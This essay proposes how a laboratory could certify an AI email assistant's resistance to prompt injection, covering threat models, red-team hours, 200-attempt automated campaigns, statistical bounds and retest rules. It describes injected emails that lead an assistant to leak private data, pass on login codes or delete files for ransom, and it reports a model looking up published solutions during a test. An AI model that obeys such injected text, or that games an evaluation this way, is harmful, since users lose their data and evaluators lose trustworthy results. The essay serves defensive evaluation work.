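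| Part | Terms for the email assistant | Earlier failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Version and configuration | Version 4.2, with its exact model, hidden instructions, filter, settings and tools | Rounding a model's parameters restored material that unlearning had removed. |
| Threat model | An outsider who knows the defence's design and can make 200 attempts, on the victim's assistant or on a copy | A certified camera's evaluation assumed that nobody could attach a malicious device to its network. |
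| Privacy claim | Differentially private training, with $\varepsilon=2$ for each customer | Good average scores hid the total exposure of single records. |
| Access to the design | Testers get the documentation, the filter's code and its scores. | Attacks on MELON succeeded more often once the attacker had read its code. |
| Attack budget | Three expert teams with 120 hours each, and 60 automated campaigns of up to 200 attempts | ETSI's standard sets no minimum effort, so a company can stop after a few old injections. |
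| Human and automated tests | Both, adapted to this product | An automated search missed nearly a third of the cases that people broke. |
| Pass criteria | No serious success by any team in its first 40 hours, or in any campaign | The AI Act lets providers choose their own thresholds. |
| False alarms | The filter blocks at most 1 in 1,000 legitimate messages. | Anthropic's first filters refused 44 percent of traffic. |
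| Public report | Scope, methods, hours and results, without the attack texts | HubSpot published no method or results for its security test. |
| Expiry | After six months | Common Criteria certificates can last five years, while experts find new jailbreaks in hours. |
| Retest | After any change on a published list | Rules that reward an unchanged product discourage developers from fixing its filter. |

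### What the certificate covers

A buyer would learn little from a certificate for the bare model, because the success of an attack also depends on how the model is deployed and configured. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the success rate reached 57.1 percent by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards running. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, browser attacks on the older Opus 4.8 without safeguards succeeded 31.5 percent of the time with extended thinking and 17.8 percent without it. The certificate for the assistant therefore has to specify the thinking setting as well as the environment.

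The threat model excludes anyone who has stolen the user's password. It also excludes governments, because a laboratory shouldn't certify protection against an attacker it can't imitate. Gekker and colleagues, who want red-teaming requirements matched to tiers of attacker, say no commercial service can fully simulate a highly resourced state.

Some successful attacks matter more than others. In CAISI's tests, the planted tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to mailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI points out that the second kind deserves attention even if it rarely works. A successful attack on the email assistant counts as "serious" if the assistant sends private data to an outsider, passes on a login code, or writes to other people on the attacker's orders. The laboratory also reports how often attackers can distort a summary,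 but the certificate sets no limit on that.

The privacy claim applies to each customer whose mail the developer used for training, rather than to each message. The laboratory checks the proof and the code. It also adds mail from invented customers to the training data and tests whether an attack can find it. The developer therefore has to hire the laboratory before training starts, which most developers would find inconvenient.

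### How the testers work

The laboratory starts with known attacks because they take little effort to run, and a product that fails them needs no further testing. It could draw on public collections such as *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), which gathers attacks from an adaptive prompt-injection challenge.

Three expert teams then work separately, so that one team's hunch doesn't influence the others. Gekker and colleagues recommend that specifications state the amount of expert time and the operating budget, because vague guidance lets a company put too little into the exercise and still claim compliance. Their advice is mainly about protecting AI laboratories from theft, but it also applies here. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds that testers need at least the same means as the attackers they stand in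 for, and a good incentive to succeed. The laboratory could pay a bonus for every serious success.

If a team has succeeded by the end of its first 40 hours, the developer repairs the weakness, and all three teams get another 40 hours to attack the repaired version. Without that second round, the developer could just train the filter to recognise the texts that succeeded. The teams also report weaknesses they noticed but couldn't exploit, since a better attacker might exploit them.

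Finally, a program attacks the repaired version in 60 campaigns. Each campaign combines a user's task, such as "summarise today's mail", with a harmful goal. The program has up to 200 attempts, has access to the filter's scores, and builds on the texts that came closest to succeeding, including those from the human teams. In the 2025 retest of language-model defences, most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so 200 is a reasonable limit for an ordinary attacker, though a determined one could make more attempts.

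### What 300 failed attempts prove

Suppose the laboratory ran a simpler test, with 300 independent attempts and no success. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

If the true success rate were above 1 percent, 300 failures in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. For $n$ failures and no successes, the *rule of three* puts the upper bound on the rate at roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$.

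One percent sounds small, but email is free. At a true rate of 1 percent, an attacker with 200 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87$$

An attacker with 200 attempts could therefore break a product 87 percent of the time even if it had blocked all 300 attacks in the laboratory's test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly describes a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. To show that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeds at most 5 percent of the time, the laboratory would need to run about 11,700 attacks without a single success.

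Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and real ones usually aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7 percent for a single strong attack. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38 percent of cases after ten attempts and in over 99 percent after 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some targets are probably much harder than others, as in CAISI's repeated trials.

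Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. In the contests between language models, attackers did far better when they could remember their failures. A single-attempt rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk from repeated attempts.

The certificate avoids this problem by counting each campaign of 200 attempts as one trial. Attempts within a campaign can depend on each other in any way, as long as the laboratory picks the 60 combinations of task and goal at random. If no campaign succeeds, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5 percent on the chance that a campaign succeeds. The total is 12,000 attempts, nearly the same as before, but the result no longer depends on the false assumption that attempts are independent.

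A laboratory can also get too low an upper bound by counting repeats as separate attempts. Suppose its 300 attempts are ten texts sent 30 times each, and each text either always works or never does. The laboratory has then effectively tested only ten texts, and the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Even a careful bound covers only attacks like those in the test. The laboratory samples only attacks that its own program and testers produce, but a real attacker may think of a different one. Testing 300 old injections would give the same 1 percent bound, and testing more of them would lower the bound without making it more relevant to new attacks.

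The same limit applies to impressive published results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3 percent on the share of such scenarios in which the attacks Anthropic used would succeed.

### Hours to the first success

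The certificate also records how many hours of expert work it took to reach the first serious success, because the laboratory can measure that time but no formula can estimate the chance that somebody thinks of a new attack.

Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each tester, showing how many harmful requests the tester has got the model to answer over time. One tester might need 60 hours for the first success but only a few minutes for each one after that, because a single trick defeats the whole defence. Another might also need 60 hours for the first, then 20 more for every new task. The first case is far worse for users, even though the time to first success is the same.

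Measuring an attack in hours of work also lets us compare its cost with its reward. Suppose an attack on the email assistant takes 40 hours at $100 an hour and succeeds against 5 percent of users, whose mailboxes are worth $20 each to a criminal. The attacker spends $4,000 and earns $200 in a company with 200 users, or $10,000 if there are 10,000 users. A 40-hour limit might be enough for the small product but too low for the large one, unless the developer can spot and block the attack early.

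Clymer and colleagues apply a more detailed version of this reasoning to people who want to misuse a model. They estimate the remaining risk by combining the testers' curves with estimates of how long such people would keep trying. The result depends heavily on expert guesses about attackers' patience, but the guesses are written down, so others can dispute them.

Expert hours also have weaknesses. They depend on who the experts are, and better attack software could make last year's figure obsolete. Three teams are a very small sample. If all three fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is still 63 percent. The hours are useful alongside the campaigns, which provide a large sample but little of the imagination that the teams bring.

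### False alarms

The laboratory measures false alarms with the same settings it uses for the attack tests. At the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, someone who gets 100 legitimate messages a day would lose one about every ten days. By the rule of three, the laboratory needs 3,000 legitimate messages without a false alarm to support that limit.

The sample has to include the legitimate messages that look most like attacks, such as a colleague's request to forward a file. The laboratory also checks that the assistant completes nearly as many tasks as it would without the defence. Otherwise the developer could pass by making an assistant that seldom sends anything.

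### Reports, expiry and retests

Developers' current reports are hard to compare. VentureBeat reviewed documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four kinds of use, some with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one kind of use, based on known attacks, and Google had published none.

Even a well-described attack success rate is easy to misread. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment and reported a success rate of 1.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate is the share of individual attacks that worked, so the share of environments in which at least one of the 100 worked could be much higher. The certificate's report would therefore give the share of campaigns that succeeded within 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts, in the same format for every product.

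The changes that force a retest include a new model, a new tool, a new source of outside text and a different thinking setting. UK AISI gives similar reasons for retesting, such as a new fine-tuning interface or newly discovered ways to circumvent a model's safeguards. A newly published attack can therefore trigger a retest even if the developer has changed nothing.

A system needs a full retest when its model changes, even if the new model is better at everything else. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded 3.7 percent of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 29.7 percent of the time against Claude Mythos 5, both with extended thinking. Replacing Opus 5 with Mythos 5 would make these attacks about eight times as likely to succeed when there are no safeguards.

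Urgent repairs need a different rule, because a developer who has to wait for a laboratory may leave a known vulnerability unfixed. The developer can install the repair at once, and the certificate is marked "under review" until the laboratory has rerun the campaigns and given one team 40 hours with the new version. If the review takes more than 30 days, the certificate lapses.

### Objections

Once a test is public, developers can train for it. CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up published solutions three times while working on a public collection of hacking exercises. Those exercises tested ability, but a filter trained on published attacks would also get an inflated score. techUK (2024) reports that the UK institute planned to keep details of its methods confidential for this reason.

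The certificate can be more open, because its procedure contains no answers to memorise. Testers write the attacks after they have studied the finished defence, and the tasks stay secret until then. A developer could prepare by attacking the product in the same way and fixing the weaknesses found, which the certificate should encourage. Developers may still learn a laboratory's habits, so a scheme should change the testers from time to time.

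Models also change faster than laboratories can issue certificates. Buscemi and colleagues say the AI Act calls for monitoring throughout a system's life rather than one-time certification. A program can repeat the campaigns cheaply, but not the teams' work. If the developer replaced the model every month, the certificate would be under review most of the time.

One solution is to put the protection in an ordinary program outside the model, which changes less often. Suppose this program makes the assistant ask the user before it writes to a new address. The laboratory can test the program thoroughly once, and a new model can't switch it off. The developer could then certify the narrower claim that no email can make the assistant write to a stranger without the user's consent.

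Cost is a harder problem to solve. At an assumed $250 an hour, the teams' 360 hours cost $90,000, so two certificates a year would cost $180,000 before any retests. A large company could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to give up the product or the certificate. A small developer can reduce the cost by building an assistant that only drafts messages, since there is less to attack. Developers who use the same model could also share some of the testing. Large companies would still have an advantage with either measure, and requiring fewer hours for small firms would leave their customers with weaker evidence.

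Detailed reports could help attackers. CAISI found that attacks that beat robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Publishing the text that defeated a well-defended assistant would therefore put customers of weaker assistants at risk. The laboratory gives the texts only to the developer and publishes the kind of attack, the hours spent and the success rates. Attackers could still use those figures to pick the easiest target, but they can also find weak products by trying them, and buyers need the figures to avoid those products.

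The hardest objection to answer is that buyers will trust the certificate too much. Cullen and colleagues warn of "security theater" from mathematical guarantees, and an assessor's logo could have the same effect on a buyer who never reads the report. Nobody has shown that a warning would prevent this, but the first page could carry a plain one, such as "Attackers may still succeed. Three expert teams failed to break this version in 40 hours each." Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether organisations that do well in assessments have fewer incidents, and whether poor assessments create a false sense of security. Until there are results, an employer who buys a certified assistant should still keep logs and restrict what the assistant can send.

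### A pass, a level or a plain report

A pass-or-fail certificate is the easiest to use, because a purchasing department can require it without employing anyone who understands prompt injection. But a team breaking a product after 39 hours is almost the same result as a team breaking it after 41, and the certificate would keep the first product off the market and allow the second. A developer also has little reason to improve a product that has passed.

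Graded levels reduce both problems. The lowest level might require only the automated campaigns, which could be enough for an assistant that drafts messages. The next would add the three teams, and the highest would give those teams several times as long. Small firms could start at the lowest level, and buyers could match the level to the harm they fear, much as they can under Common Criteria. But a seller could mislead buyers by advertising the lowest level simply as "certified".

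A third possibility is to publish the results and let readers judge. techUK says UK AISI did not intend its early evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". Publishing the results is the most honest choice when nobody knows which success rate is acceptable, but a small employer may not know how to use a table of them. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI asks what thresholds developers should set for a given level of risk, because measurements without thresholds don't settle whether to release a product.

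The plain report in a standard format looks like the best place to start. The limits of 40 hours and 5 percent per campaign are guesses, as any scheme's limits would be if it started now. Once laboratories have tested a few dozen products in the same way, and real attackers have targeted some of them, a scheme could set its levels from evidence.
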